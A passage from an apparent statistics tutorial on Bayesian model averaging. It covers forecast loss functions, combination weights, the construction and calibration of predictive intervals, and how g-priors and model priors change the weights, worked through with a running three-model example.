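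The difference can be even more striking. In an analysis of a chemical experiment with three possible effects, Barbieri and Berger compared the model with all three and the three models that each left one out. The full model had a probability of just 0.13, while the most probable model had 0.46. But each effect was missing from only one of the four models, so every inclusion probability was above one half and the full model was the median probability model. It also had the lowest expected loss, 9.41 against 10.03. (They do not recommend the prior behind these particular numbers.)

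A model with a probability above one half is always the median probability model, so A would be the median probability model in the running example. B's mean is still a better forecast of the next observation than A's. The theorem concerns the average over many future predictor values, and a model can be closest to the BMA forecast on average without being closest at every value. Barbieri and Berger show that even with only three models, a forecaster can learn almost nothing from the posterior probabilities alone about which model predicts best. The forecaster also needs to know where the models' forecasts lie relative to each other.

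The rule can fail badly when predictors are nearly identical. Merlise Clyde suggested a case in which three or more such predictors all track the outcome closely, but each candidate regression contains at most one of them. With three, each has an inclusion probability of about one third, so the rule leaves them all out and picks the intercept-only regression, which is the worst candidate.

*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) considers exact copies of one predictor under a g-prior, with the other predictors uncorrelated. It shows that the best model includes at least one copy whenever the probability that at least one belongs is above one half, even if no single copy reaches that level. In a nearly exhaustive study of two correlated predictors, correlation made the median probability model slightly worse but hurt the most probable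 model more.

### Other losses, other forecasts

The mean is the best forecast only for squared error. Under *absolute error*, a miss of two units counts twice as much as a miss of one, and the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast by a small step brings it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast, so the best forecast has half the probability on each side.

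The median of the combined distribution in the running example is about 2.38. Its expected absolute error is 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the mean of 2.7 and 0.94 for A's mean. The median is lower than the mean because it hardly depends on how far away C's mean is. If C's mean were 60 instead of 6, the mean of the combined distribution would rise to 8.1, while the median would stay at 2.38.

The law of total expectation does not hold for medians. Each model's distribution is symmetric, so the models' medians are also 2, 3 and 6, and their weighted average is 2.7, which is not the median of the combined distribution. Taking the weighted average of the models' point forecasts works for the mean, but a forecaster who wants the median must first combine the distributions and then find the median of the result.

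Many practical losses are asymmetric; for a hospital, preparing too few beds may be worse than preparing too many. Suppose each unit of under-forecasting adds u to the loss and each unit of over-forecasting adds v. The small-step argument then shows that the best forecast is the point with a share u/(u + v) of the probability below it, which is a *quantile* of the distribution. If under-forecasting is three times as bad per unit, the best forecast is the 75 per cent quantile, about 3.05 in the running example.

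This kind of forecast can be very sensitive to the cost ratio when the models disagree. The best forecast is about 3.9 at a ratio of 8 to 1 and about 5.3 at 10 to 1. Almost no probability lies between the outcomes that B and C predict, so a small change in the required share moves the quantile across most of the gap. A manager who can't say whether a shortage costs eight or ten times as much as a surplus would do better to see the whole distribution.

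A different loss justifies choosing one model. Mattei matches model selection to *0–1 loss*, which is 1 for naming the wrong model and 0 for naming the right one, however far apart their forecasts are. Under that loss the forecaster should name A, and would be right with probability 0.6. Fernández, Ley and Steel, in *Benchmark Priors for Bayesian Model Averaging*, mention a more practical reason to drop predictors, which is that some cost more to collect than they add to the forecast's value. The forecaster still needs the posterior model probabilities to compute the expected loss of each option.

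### Weights based on past errors

Posterior probabilities are only one source of weights. Steel, in *Bayesian Model Averaging and Forecasting*, lists equal weights and weights based on historical performance as alternatives. Bates and Granger's weights, from their 1969 work on airline passengers, are of the historical kind. Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances s₁² and s₂² and covariance c. A combination that gives the first a weight of w and the second 1 − w has an error variance of

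w² s₁² + (1 − w)² s₂² + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the first forecast:

w = (s₂² − c) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 4. If the errors are uncorrelated, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combination has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the better forecast. If the correlation is 0.5, the first forecast gets all the weight. If it is 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, so they can't be posterior model probabilities, which are never negative. The negative weight is reasonable here because the second forecast tends to miss in the same direction as the first but by more, so subtracting part of it cancels some of the shared error.

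Bates and Granger's method combines two forecasts using the fixed weights that minimize error variance, whereas BMA weights each model by the probability that it produced the data. Their method needs no priors or likelihoods, but it needs a record of how both forecasts performed on the same occasions. If that record is short, the estimated variances and covariance of the forecast errors can be badly off.

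The two can lead to the same weights. Suppose the first forecast comes from the true model and already uses all the relevant information in the second. Its errors are then unrelated to the difference between the two forecasts, so c equals s₁² and the formula gives w = 1. With enough data, BMA would also give the true model nearly all the weight.

They differ when each forecast contains information that the other lacks. Take the uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 4 again, and suppose each forecast is the centre of a normal model with the matching variance. The first model's log score would be higher by an average of ½ log 4, or 0.69, per observation. After 50 observations its log marginal likelihood would be about 35 higher on average, and BMA would in effect discard the second forecast. The BMA forecast would then have an error variance of 1, although a blend of the two could achieve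 0.8. Neither model is true here, because each omits useful information contained in the other forecast.

### An average over the prior

BMA is optimal under the forecaster's own probabilities. Given the observed data, the weighted mean minimises the expected squared error under the posterior. This is true for every possible data set, so the weighted mean also minimises the expected squared error averaged over all of them. Clyde and George describe three random draws, first of a model, then of its parameters, then of the data. If many forecasting problems were generated this way, each followed by a future observation to predict, no forecasting rule would have a lower average squared error than BMA with the same priors.

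Min and Zellner proved in 1993 that the weighted mean is the best forecast under squared error. Fernández and colleagues state that this result requires an exhaustive set of models. Steel describes a version from Raftery and Zheng's *Discussion* (2003) that assumes the data come from the combined predictive distribution. This version covers parameter estimates as well as forecasts, and a related result concerns the average coverage of intervals. Steel describes BMA as minimising "prior-weighted" mean squared error.

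Suppose a forecaster has seen only one toss of a coin and wants the probability of heads on the next. The fair-coin model and the model of unknown bias both gave the first result a probability of 0.5, so with equal prior probabilities each keeps a weight of 0.5. After a head, the fair-coin model forecasts 0.50, the model of unknown bias 0.67 and BMA 0.58. After a tail, the forecasts are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.42. The table gives the average squared distance between each forecast and the coin's true probability of heads.

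| Forecasting rule | If the coin is fair | If its bias comes from the flat prior | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-coin model only | 0 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Unknown-bias model only | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| BMA | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.035 |

BMA comes second in each of the first two columns and has the lowest average. The running example has the same pattern. Whichever model is true, that model's own mean has a lower expected squared error than the forecast of 2.7. If A is true, for example, the expected squared error is 0.25 for A's mean and 0.74 for 2.7.

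A forecaster who knew the true model would face an expected squared error of 0.25 instead of 1.66, so critics of BMA can object that a correctly chosen single model predicts better. Steel quotes the statistician Edward George's reply that choosing the correct model with certainty is "an unavailable procedure" when there is model uncertainty.

George's reply is convincing because a forecasting method should be compared with methods that somebody could use. One such method is to pick the most probable model, which is A in the running example. That choice would be right six times in ten, and its expected squared error would be 2.15. If A's probability were 0.99, picking it would be nearly as good as averaging, but averaging would then add almost no error even if A were true. Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, studied six ways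 of averaging, including BMA. For each, they identified conditions under which, in large samples, the average predicts at least as well as any of the models or predictors in it.

The average over the prior also leaves out every process that the prior rules out. Steel accepts that BMA has no guarantee if the data come from some other distribution, but sees no compelling argument for choosing any particular distribution as the true one. Barbieri and Berger tested one such case by simulating data from the curve −log(1 − x), which no polynomial in their candidate set matched, and measuring how far each method's estimate was from the curve. With 30 observations and one choice of prior, the average loss was 0.99 for the most probable model, 0.89 for the median probability model and 0.84 for BMA. With another prior, the losses were 0.88, 0.80 and 0.81, so the median probability model did very slightly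 better than BMA.

Francis Diebold warned in 1991 that BMA's point forecasts could suffer in large samples if the candidate set omits the true model. With the two forecasts whose error variances are 1 and 4, for example, more data push BMA's weights further towards one forecast, while the best blend continues to use both. Kaplan, Jude and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* that assuming a true model is hard to justify in education and the social sciences. They still used BMA to project the shares of 15-year-olds in 53 countries and economies who reach minimum proficiency in reading and mathematics.

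George is more hopeful than Diebold about averaging when every candidate model is wrong. Steel quotes George's argument that averaging in effect enlarges the set of candidates, because a weighted combination can come closer to the truth than any of its components. The two views are compatible, because George's argument applies only when several models keep substantial weight, while Diebold's warning is about samples large enough that one model has nearly all of it.

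## Predictive intervals from the combined distribution

A predictive interval shows how far the outcome might be from the point forecast of 2.7, and the forecaster can take it from the same combined distribution. For models A, B and C, the interval's width depends more on how much the models' forecasts differ than on the scatter within each model.

### Variance within and between the models

Write m_k and v_k for the mean and variance of model k's predictive distribution, w_k for its weight and m for the mean of the combined distribution. If model k is true, the expected squared distance between the outcome and m is v_k + (m_k − m)². This is the identity that showed the mean to be the best squared-error forecast, applied to one model at a time. Averaging over the models gives the total variance:

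Var(y_new | D) = Σ_k w_k v_k + Σ_k w_k (m_k − m)²

The first sum is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their means. In the running example every model has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the first sum is 0.25. The second is

0.6 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 3.3² = 1.41

The total variance is 1.66, which gives a standard deviation of 1.29. About 85 per cent of the variance comes from not knowing which model holds.

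Model C accounts for 1.09 of the total variance of 1.41, although its weight is only 0.10. If a model search had missed C, the total variance would be 0.47, about a third of the correct figure.

### Computing the interval

An *equal-tailed* 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent of the probability below it and 2.5 per cent above. To find its endpoints, the forecaster needs the distribution function F(y), the probability that the outcome is at most y. For the combined distribution this is the weighted average of the models' own distribution functions:

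F(y | D) = Σ_k w_k F_k(y | D)

The interval runs from the value where F equals 0.025 to the value where it equals 0.975. No simple formula gives these values, but F never decreases, so a computer can find them by repeated halving. The lower endpoint must lie between the smallest and largest of the models' own 2.5 per cent quantiles, which are 1.02 and 5.02. The computer evaluates F at the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the endpoint, and repeats. Ten halvings narrow the range to a width of about 0.004.

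The interval for the running example is 1.13 to 6.34. Nearly all the probability below 1.13 comes from A, and nearly all the probability above 6.34 comes from C. The upper endpoint is C's 75 per cent quantile, because a quarter of C's weight of 0.10 is 0.025.

A small change in the weight of a distant model can therefore move an endpoint a long way. If C's weight were 0.03, with A still twice as probable as B, the upper endpoint would be 5.52. At a weight of 0.02, C would no longer fill the upper tail by itself, and the endpoint would drop to 4.08.

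Simulation is often easier, especially when the models have no convenient distribution functions:

1. Draw a model from the candidate set, with probability equal to its weight.
2. Draw parameter values from that model's posterior.
3. Draw an outcome from the model at those parameter values.
4. Repeat many times, sort the outcomes, and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent.

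Each pass through the first three steps gives one draw from the combined distribution. Using the best-fitting parameter values in step 2 would usually make the interval too narrow, because it would leave out the uncertainty about the parameters.

The endpoints also contain simulation error. With 10,000 draws in the running example, the standard error is about 0.015 for the lower endpoint and 0.025 for the upper one. The upper endpoint is less precise because only about 1,000 of the draws come from C. Four times as many draws would halve both standard errors.

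### Four intervals for models A, B and C

Many ranges contain 95 per cent of a distribution, and some common shortcuts produce ranges that contain less. The table compares four intervals that an analyst might report as "95 per cent" in the running example.

| Interval | Range | Total length | Probability it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 1.13 to 6.34 | 5.2 | 95% |
| Highest-density | 0.92 to 3.91 and 5.48 to 6.52 | 4.0 | 95% |
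| Mean ± 1.96 standard deviations | 0.17 to 5.23 | 5.1 | 91% |
| Averaged endpoints | 1.72 to 3.68 | 2.0 | 70% |

The equal-tailed interval suits a forecaster who must report one unbroken range, or who cares separately about outcomes that are too high and too low. It also remains equal-tailed when the scale changes. For example, the endpoints for the logarithm of a positive quantity are the logarithms of the original endpoints. Its weakness here is that it includes the gap between B and C, where the stretch from 4 to 5 takes up a fifth of the interval's length but holds less than 1 per cent of the probability.

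A *highest-density* region leaves such gaps out. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes how to find one by drawing the density and lowering a horizontal line until the values where the curve is above the line hold 95 per cent of the probability. Those values form the region. It is the shortest region with that probability, because lower-density values would need more length to hold the same amount. When the density has separate peaks, the region can be in separate pieces.

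Minimizing expected loss gives the same region. Suppose the forecaster loses one unit for each unit of the region's length and k units if the region misses the outcome. The region should then contain every value whose density is above 1/k. In the running example, the cutoff density for the 95 per cent region is about 0.047, so that region is right for a forecaster who considers a miss as bad as about 21 extra units of length.

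*Prediction Sets for High-Dimensional Mixture of Experts Models* (2022) applies the method to mixtures of normal distributions by cutting the line into short segments and approximating the probability in each. One can then add segments in descending order of density until they contain 95 per cent of the probability. O'Neill's *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions* shows how to compute the region from a distribution's density and quantile functions, including when the density has several peaks.

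Rob Hyndman recommended highest-density regions for forecasting in *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models* (1995), because an interval centred on the mean may not suit a forecast distribution that is skewed or has several peaks. These regions work well when the user can prepare for two distinct scenarios, such as a river that either stays within its banks or floods. They work less well when a contract or budget needs a single range. They also depend on the scale, so converting the highest-density region for log growth into percentages does not give the highest-density region for percentage growth.

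The third interval uses only the mean and variance. It works well when the combined distribution is close to normal, for instance when the models' means differ little compared with the scatter within each model. Here it misses C's centre, and would contain the outcome only 6 per cent of the time if C were true. It also extends 0.75 units below 0.92, a region with less than 1 per cent of the probability. The interval could perform worse with other distributions, since Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 74 per cent of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

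Averaging the models' means gives the right point forecast, but averaging the endpoints of their 95 per cent intervals gives an interval that is too narrow. The models' intervals are 1.02 to 2.98 for A, 2.02 to 3.98 for B and 5.02 to 6.98 for C, and the weighted averages of their endpoints are 1.72 and 3.68. This interval is no wider than a single model's and holds only 70 per cent of the combined distribution's probability, slightly less than the 72 per cent in A's own interval.

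### Averaging quantiles

An analyst can average every quantile this way, not only the two endpoints. In the running example, this produces a normal distribution with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which excludes all of the 1.41 variance between models. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that with equal weights the two methods always give the same mean and that averaging quantiles gives the lower variance.

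Some forecasters want the lower variance that comes from averaging quantiles. Taylor and Meng call the tendency to spread forecasts out a significant problem with averaging experts' probabilities. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, written for epidemic forecasting, bases the choice between the two methods on what the disagreement between forecasts represents. Averaging probabilities keeps the differences as real uncertainty, while averaging quantiles treats them as something like sampling error. If five laboratories estimate the same distribution from five small samples, the differences between their estimates are mostly noise, and averaging the quantiles can remove some of it.

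BMA's weights represent uncertainty about which model is true, so the interval should reflect disagreement between the models. Averaging quantiles has also done poorly when applied to experts' judgments. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) found that a test at the 5 per cent level would reject the accuracy of the averaged quantiles in 28 of 49 studies.

### When the mean is an unlikely outcome

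The mean of 2.7 is a plausible outcome in the running example. A and B overlap so much that they form a single hump with a peak near 2.1, and the density at 2.7 is almost three quarters of its peak value.

Suppose only A and C were in the candidate set, with equal weights. The mean would be 4, halfway between them, and the density there would be about 1,500 times lower than at either peak. A forecast of 4 would still minimise the expected squared error, but a reader who took it as the most likely value would be badly wrong.

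A mixture of two normal distributions with equal weights and the same standard deviation has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. With unequal weights, the means must be even further apart. When the means are far enough apart to produce two peaks, a forecaster should report the highest-density region or show the whole curve alongside the mean.

### Calibration on average over the prior

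*Calibrated probabilistic mesoscale forecasting with ensembles via Bayesian model averaging* (Raftery, Balabdaoui and Gneiting, 2004) calls a forecast calibrated if, in the long run, 90 per cent of its 90 per cent intervals contain the true value. BMA intervals have this property under the same conditions that make the weighted mean optimal.

To prove it, suppose a computer generates many forecasting problems by Clyde and George's three draws and then generates one further outcome for each problem. The forecaster sees the data D and reports an interval I(D) that holds 95 per cent of the BMA predictive distribution. In this setting the BMA distribution is exactly the distribution of y_new given D. For any particular data set, the interval therefore contains the outcome with probability 0.95. Averaging over all the data sets leaves that number unchanged:

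P(y_new ∈ I(D)) = E[P(y_new ∈ I(D) | D)] = 0.95

The forecaster may use equal-tailed intervals, highest-density regions or any other rule, as long as each interval or region contains 95 per cent of the combined distribution. An interval with averaged endpoints does not meet this condition. For a count, such as the number of patients, a range usually has to contain slightly more than 95 per cent, so the average coverage is at least 95 per cent.

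Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Comparing methods for statistical inference with model uncertainty*, stress that the result holds on average over the prior. A prior used this way describes the range of cases over which the analyst averages a method's performance, and they list several names for it, including "world distribution" and "practical distribution". The guarantee is useful to the extent that the prior resembles the range of problems a forecaster meets.

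Average coverage can hide large differences between models. Given the data in the running example, the equal-tailed interval contains the next outcome with a probability of about 96 per cent if A is true, 100 per cent if B is true and 75 per cent if C is true. Weighting these by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gives 95 per cent. The highest-density region has probabilities of 98, 96 and 70 per cent, with the same weighted average. Both are most likely to miss the outcome if C is true, which reduces overall coverage least because C has the lowest weight. A forecaster who most needs protection if C is true should not rely on the 95 per cent figure.

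Coverage can also vary with the parameters inside a single model. Suppose observations are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ, whose prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. After one observation x, the predictive distribution has mean x/2 and variance 1.5, so the 95 per cent interval is x/2 ± 2.40. Over repeated data sets, this interval contains the next observation 97 per cent of the time if θ is 0 but only 79 per cent of the time if θ is 3. Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95 per cent because values like 3 are rare.

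Frequentist statisticians usually want an interval to reach its stated coverage whatever the true process is. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, note that BMA intervals generally achieve this coverage only if the models are correctly specified. *CBMA* (2025) addresses this weakness with a conformal correction, which adjusts the prediction set according to how well the observed data conform to the forecasts.

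### Why the full mixture has the best expected log score

An interval reduces the combined distribution to a few numbers. If a forecaster wants to publish a whole distribution, the best choice by expected log score is again the BMA mixture.

Let p be the BMA predictive density and g any other density the forecaster might publish. If outcomes follow p, the expected advantage of p in log score is

E[log p(y_new)] − E[log g(y_new)] = ∫ p(y) log[p(y)/g(y)] dy

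This integral is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of g from p, the expected loss in log score from forecasting with g when p is true. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, and so the average of log(g/p) under p is at most ∫ g(y) dy − ∫ p(y) dy, which is zero. The two expected scores are equal only when g and p are the same distribution. Mattei calls the log score *strictly proper* because a forecaster can maximise the expected score only by publishing the distribution they believe.

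In the running example, the full mixture has an expected log score of about −1.3. A single normal distribution with the same mean and variance scores −1.7, B alone scores −3.7, and A alone scores −4.5. As with squared error, B does better than A, even though A is more probable, because B is closer to C.

Madigan and Raftery published the comparison between BMA and single models in 1994. It assumes that outcomes exactly follow the BMA distribution, which Mattei calls a strong assumption. The argument also applies to averages over a continuous quantity. *Bayesian Adaptive Lasso* (2010) uses the same integral for the settings that control how strongly a regression shrinks its coefficients, comparing averaging over them with fixing them at one value.

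A weaker guarantee holds however the outcome arises. The mixture's density at any value is at least w_k times the density under model k, so its log score is never more than log(1/w_k) below that model's. This limit is 0.51 for A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C. A single model has no such guarantee, and if the outcome is 6, A's log score is −32.2 while the mixture's is −2.5.

### Checking intervals against outcomes

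The simplest check is to count how many intervals contain the outcome, using new data because the model has already adapted to the data used to fit it. In a comment published with Hoeting and colleagues' tutorial, David Draper gave the example of a regression with all 13 body measurements. Its nominal 90 per cent intervals covered 95.0 per cent of the men used to fit it and 86.4 per cent of the others. The 86.4 per cent figure has a standard error of 3.3 points, so it is not clearly different from 90 per cent. When Draper simulated ten times as much data with a similar structure, coverage was 90.6 per cent for the data used in fitting and 89.2 per cent for the rest.

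Annual economic forecasts offer far fewer chances to check coverage. With 20 independent forecasts, intervals with 95 per cent coverage contain every outcome 36 per cent of the time, and intervals with 90 per cent coverage do so 12 per cent of the time. A perfect record over 20 years is therefore weak evidence that coverage is 95 per cent.

Forecasts should also be *sharp*, because a forecaster could reach 95 per cent coverage with useless intervals, by giving the whole number line 19 times out of 20 and an empty range the other time. For weather forecasts, Raftery and colleagues define sharp as more concentrated than forecasts from climatology alone.

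The *interval score* combines coverage and length. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. At 95 per cent, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the observation falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 units of length. Raising the lower endpoint shortens the interval but increases the expected penalty at a rate of 2/α times the probability below that endpoint. The two effects balance when that probability is α/2. The same argument applies to the upper endpoint, so the equal-tailed interval has the best expected score.

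In the running example, that score is 5.7, compared with 8.2 for the mean ± 1.96 standard deviations, 13.7 for the averaged endpoints, and 16.8 for A's own interval. This form of the score does not apply to a highest-density region made up of two separate intervals.

The *probability integral transform* (PIT) checks the whole distribution. For each forecast, the analyst computes F at the outcome, which is the share of the predictive distribution at or below that value. In the running example, an outcome of 3 gives 0.74 and an outcome of 6 gives 0.95. If the forecasts are calibrated and the outcome is continuous, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. An equal-tailed 95 per cent interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value lies between 0.025 and 0.975, and the same reasoning applies at other levels, so a histogram of the PIT values checks the equal-tailed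 intervals at every level together.

Too many values near 0 and 1 in the histogram suggest that the forecasts are too narrow, and too many in the middle suggest that they are too wide. A slope suggests that the forecasts are systematically too high or too low.

*Progression to the mean* (2026) tested Bayesian models that predict patients' risks by comparing each posterior distribution with a value treated as the patient's true risk. The 95 per cent intervals had acceptable coverage for all the methods, but the PIT-style check suggested that two of the priors shifted the distributions slightly downwards, which the coverage results had not revealed.

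### Intervals for coefficients

Economists often want an interval for the effect of a predictor, such as the change in growth for each point on the interest rate. Unlike a predictive interval for next year's growth, this interval leaves out the random error in individual observations, so it can shrink towards a single point as data accumulate. Under BMA, the coefficient's distribution also has a *point mass* at zero, meaning a positive probability of being exactly zero, because some models leave the predictor out. This probability is one minus the posterior inclusion probability. In one published example, a variable called Time had an inclusion probability of 0.445, so its coefficient had a probability of 0.555 of being exactly zero, as Raftery confirmed in a mailing-list reply.

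The lump of probability at zero can make an ordinary interval misleading. Suppose a predictor has an inclusion probability of 0.9 and that, in the models that include it, its coefficient is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The 2.5 per cent quantile is then zero, because the distribution function jumps from almost 0 to 0.10 there. The equal-tailed 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 2.96 and contains 97.5 per cent of the probability, but almost none of it lies strictly between 0 and 0.5. It would be clearer to report the inclusion probability of 0.9 and, separately, a 95 per cent interval of 1.02 to 2.98 for the coefficient if the predictor belongs in the model.

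A forecast of next year's growth has no such lump, since the random error spreads out the outcomes under every model. The forecast also refers to the same quantity in every model, which Mattei gives as a condition for averaging. A coefficient may refer to different quantities in different models. For example, the effect of interest rates with share prices held fixed is different from their effect when share prices can also move.

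Software can make the two kinds of interval easy to confuse. The function *bma_inference* in the R package bayesics (2026) draws coefficients from their model-averaged distribution and returns intervals for them. By default, it takes enough draws that, with 99 per cent probability, the simulation error in the endpoints is at most 0.4 per cent of the outcome's standard deviation. To forecast a new observation, an analyst still has to combine the drawn coefficients with the new predictor values and add a random error.

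## How prior choices change the weights and the forecast

The forecast of 2.7 and its intervals use weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but other reasonable priors for the parameters or the models would have produced different weights. Steel warns that model weights are typically quite sensitive to the priors, while conclusions within a single model are usually much more robust. He adds that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows.

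Yao and colleagues describe a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1, with a normal prior centred at 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The prior is nearly flat over that range. Increasing its standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 would keep it nearly flat there, but would cut the model's posterior odds by a factor of about 10 or 100, respectively.

The marginal likelihood is the product of a model's one-step-ahead predictive densities, so a wide prior can lower it through the first forecast alone. Suppose observations are normal with variance 1. One model fixes their mean at 0, and a rival gives the mean a normal prior centred at 0. If the first observation is close to 0, the rival's predictive density there is about 0.04 when its prior has a standard deviation of 10, and about 0.0004 when the standard deviation is 1,000. After that observation, the two versions of the rival make almost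 the same forecasts, so the marginal likelihood of the wide version stays about 100 times lower.

After 100 observations with an average of 0.25, the rival model's forecasts of the next observation under the two priors differ by at most 0.00003. But if the rival and the fixed-mean model start with equal probability, the rival's posterior probability is 0.19 under the narrower prior and 0.002 under the wider one. The BMA forecast is therefore 0.046 with the narrower prior and 0.0006 with the wider one.

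If the average stayed at 0.25 for 10,000 observations, the evidence for the rival would overwhelm either prior, and the factor of 100, though still present, would no longer matter. More data help in this way only when they clearly separate the models. Among dozens of candidate predictors, some will usually have effects too small for that.

In the limit, a completely flat prior gives the model a marginal likelihood of zero. Andrew Gelman objects in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011) that the weights depend crucially on untestable aspects of the prior. In *Default Priors and Predictive Performance in Bayesian Model Averaging* (2011), Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery recommend a prior that is reasonably flat where the likelihood is substantial but no wider than that requires.

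### One slope under three priors

Take a regression with 50 observations and one predictor that explains 10 per cent of the variance, and compare it with the intercept-only model at equal prior odds. Under a g-prior, the Bayes factor for the model with the predictor is

BF = (1 + g)^24 / (1 + 0.9g)^24.5

The averaged slope is the slope within that model, g/(1 + g) times the least-squares estimate, multiplied by the model's probability.

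| g | Bayes factor | Probability of the model with the predictor | Slope within that model | Averaged slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √50 ≈ 7.1 | 3.33 | 0.77 | 88% | 67% |
| 50 | 1.75 | 0.64 | 98% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% | 16% |

(Slopes are percentages of the least-squares estimate.)

Raising g from 50 to 5,000 changes the slope within the model by only 2 per cent but cuts the averaged slope by three quarters. If the least-squares line puts next year's growth 2 percentage points above average, the BMA forecast is 1.35 points above average with g = √50, 1.25 with g = 50 and 0.31 with g = 5,000.

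### The Bartlett–Lindley and information paradoxes

For large g, the Bayes factor in this example is close to 13.2/√g, so it falls toward zero as g grows. The same happens for any imperfect fit, however strong the evidence for the predictor. An analyst who chooses a huge g to be neutral therefore ends up favouring the smallest model. Liang, Paulo and colleagues (2008), in *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, call this Bartlett's paradox, after a 1957 comment by M. S. Bartlett on a related paradox of Dennis Lindley's.

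This can conflict with an ordinary significance test, a result known as Lindley's paradox. The slope in the example is 2.3 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.025, so a test at the 5 per cent level would reject the intercept-only model. But with g = 5,000, that model has a posterior probability of 0.84.

As a model's fit becomes perfect and R² approaches 1, its Bayes factor should grow without limit. With a fixed g, it instead approaches (1 + g)^((n−k−1)/2), because the formula treats a share 1/(1 + g) of the variance as unexplained even when the line passes through every point. This is called the *information paradox*. With four observations, one predictor and g = 4, the limit is 5, so the probability of the model with the predictor cannot exceed about 0.83 at equal prior odds.

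With 50 observations and g = 50, the limit on the Bayes factor is about 10^41, too high to make a noticeable difference to a forecast. Porwal and Raftery repeat their earlier argument that the information paradox has little practical importance with real data. A prior that is too wide is a greater danger to a forecast.

### Ways to set g

The **unit information prior**, g = n, carries as much information as one observation and gives the middle row of the table. Setting **g = √n** makes the prior equivalent to √n observations, about seven in the example. The penalty on the log marginal likelihood for each added predictor is then about ¼ log n, half the BIC penalty, so weak predictors keep more weight. Both choices rule out the extreme prior widths behind Bartlett's paradox but are still subject to the information paradox, because g does not depend on how well the model fits.

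**Empirical Bayes** methods estimate g from the data. The local version chooses a separate g for each model to maximise its marginal likelihood, which gives

g = max(F − 1, 0)

where F is the usual statistic for testing whether all the slopes are zero. Here F is 5.33, so g is 4.33. The model with the predictor has a probability of 0.78, and the averaged slope is 63 per cent of the least-squares estimate. A near-perfect fit makes F and therefore g very large, which removes the information paradox. Many Bayesians object that the method uses the data to choose the prior and so does not correspond to a proper Bayesian analysis.

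The **hyper-g prior** of Liang and colleagues answers that objection by treating g as unknown and giving it its own prior:

p(g) = ((a − 2)/2) (1 + g)^(−a/2)

This distribution is proper for a > 2. With a = 3, a common default, the shrinkage factor g/(1 + g) has a prior mean of 2/3 and a 45 per cent chance of exceeding 0.8. In the example, the model with the predictor has a probability of 0.70, and the averaged slope is 49 per cent of the least-squares estimate. This is the smallest slope that any of the four remedies gives, because averaging over small values of g shrinks the slope within the model to about 70 per cent of the least-squares estimate.

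Empirical Bayes and hyper-g limit the probability of the intercept-only model even when the predictor is useless. Under local empirical Bayes, the Bayes factor for the larger model can't fall below 1, because the two models are identical at g = 0. The intercept-only model's probability therefore can't exceed one half, however many data arrive. Under hyper-g with a = 3, the Bayes factor can't fall below ½, so the limit is two thirds. Liang and colleagues prove that forecasts still converge to the right values, because the estimated slope of the useless predictor shrinks to zero even though its model keeps some weight. Their hyper-g/n variant corrects the model probabilities by letting the prior on g depend on the sample size.

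A simulation study compared the methods on datasets with 100 observations and 15 uncorrelated predictors, of which 0 to 15 had real effects, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. When at least one predictor had an effect, hyper-g and empirical Bayes had nearly identical squared errors and beat the other defaults over a wide range of model sizes. When no predictor had an effect, global empirical Bayes, which estimates one g for all models, performed best. With model averaging, hyper-g and local empirical Bayes did almost as well.

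A single g can also cause trouble when effects differ greatly in size. Som, Hans and MacEachern (2016), in *A conditional Lindley paradox in Bayesian linear models*, examine mixtures of g-priors, such as hyper-g, when one coefficient is much larger than the others. The large coefficient pulls g up, which makes the prior far too wide for the small coefficients. The Bayes factor can then favor models that omit predictors with real but small effects.

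### Priors over the models

The width of the parameter prior and the prior probability of a model can offset each other. Eicher and colleagues show that multiplying a coefficient's prior standard deviation by c has about the same effect as dividing the prior odds of including that predictor by c. Raising g from 50 to 5,000 multiplies the standard deviation by 10, so it has roughly the same effect as keeping g = 50 and lowering the prior odds from 1:1 to 1:10. *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras, 2012) therefore proposes setting the two together, which makes the weights less sensitive to the width.

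Most analysts give every model the same prior probability. With p candidate predictors, this **uniform prior** includes each predictor with probability ½, independently of the others. It puts almost all the probability on medium-sized models because there are so many of them. With the 41 candidates in the growth data, the expected number of predictors is 20.5, and the prior probability of seven or fewer is about 1 in 79,000.

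An economist who expects about seven of p candidate predictors to belong in the model can set each one's prior inclusion probability to 7/p, as Sala-i-Martin and colleagues did for economic growth. The prior distribution of the number of included predictors is still fairly narrow, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 for 41 candidates.

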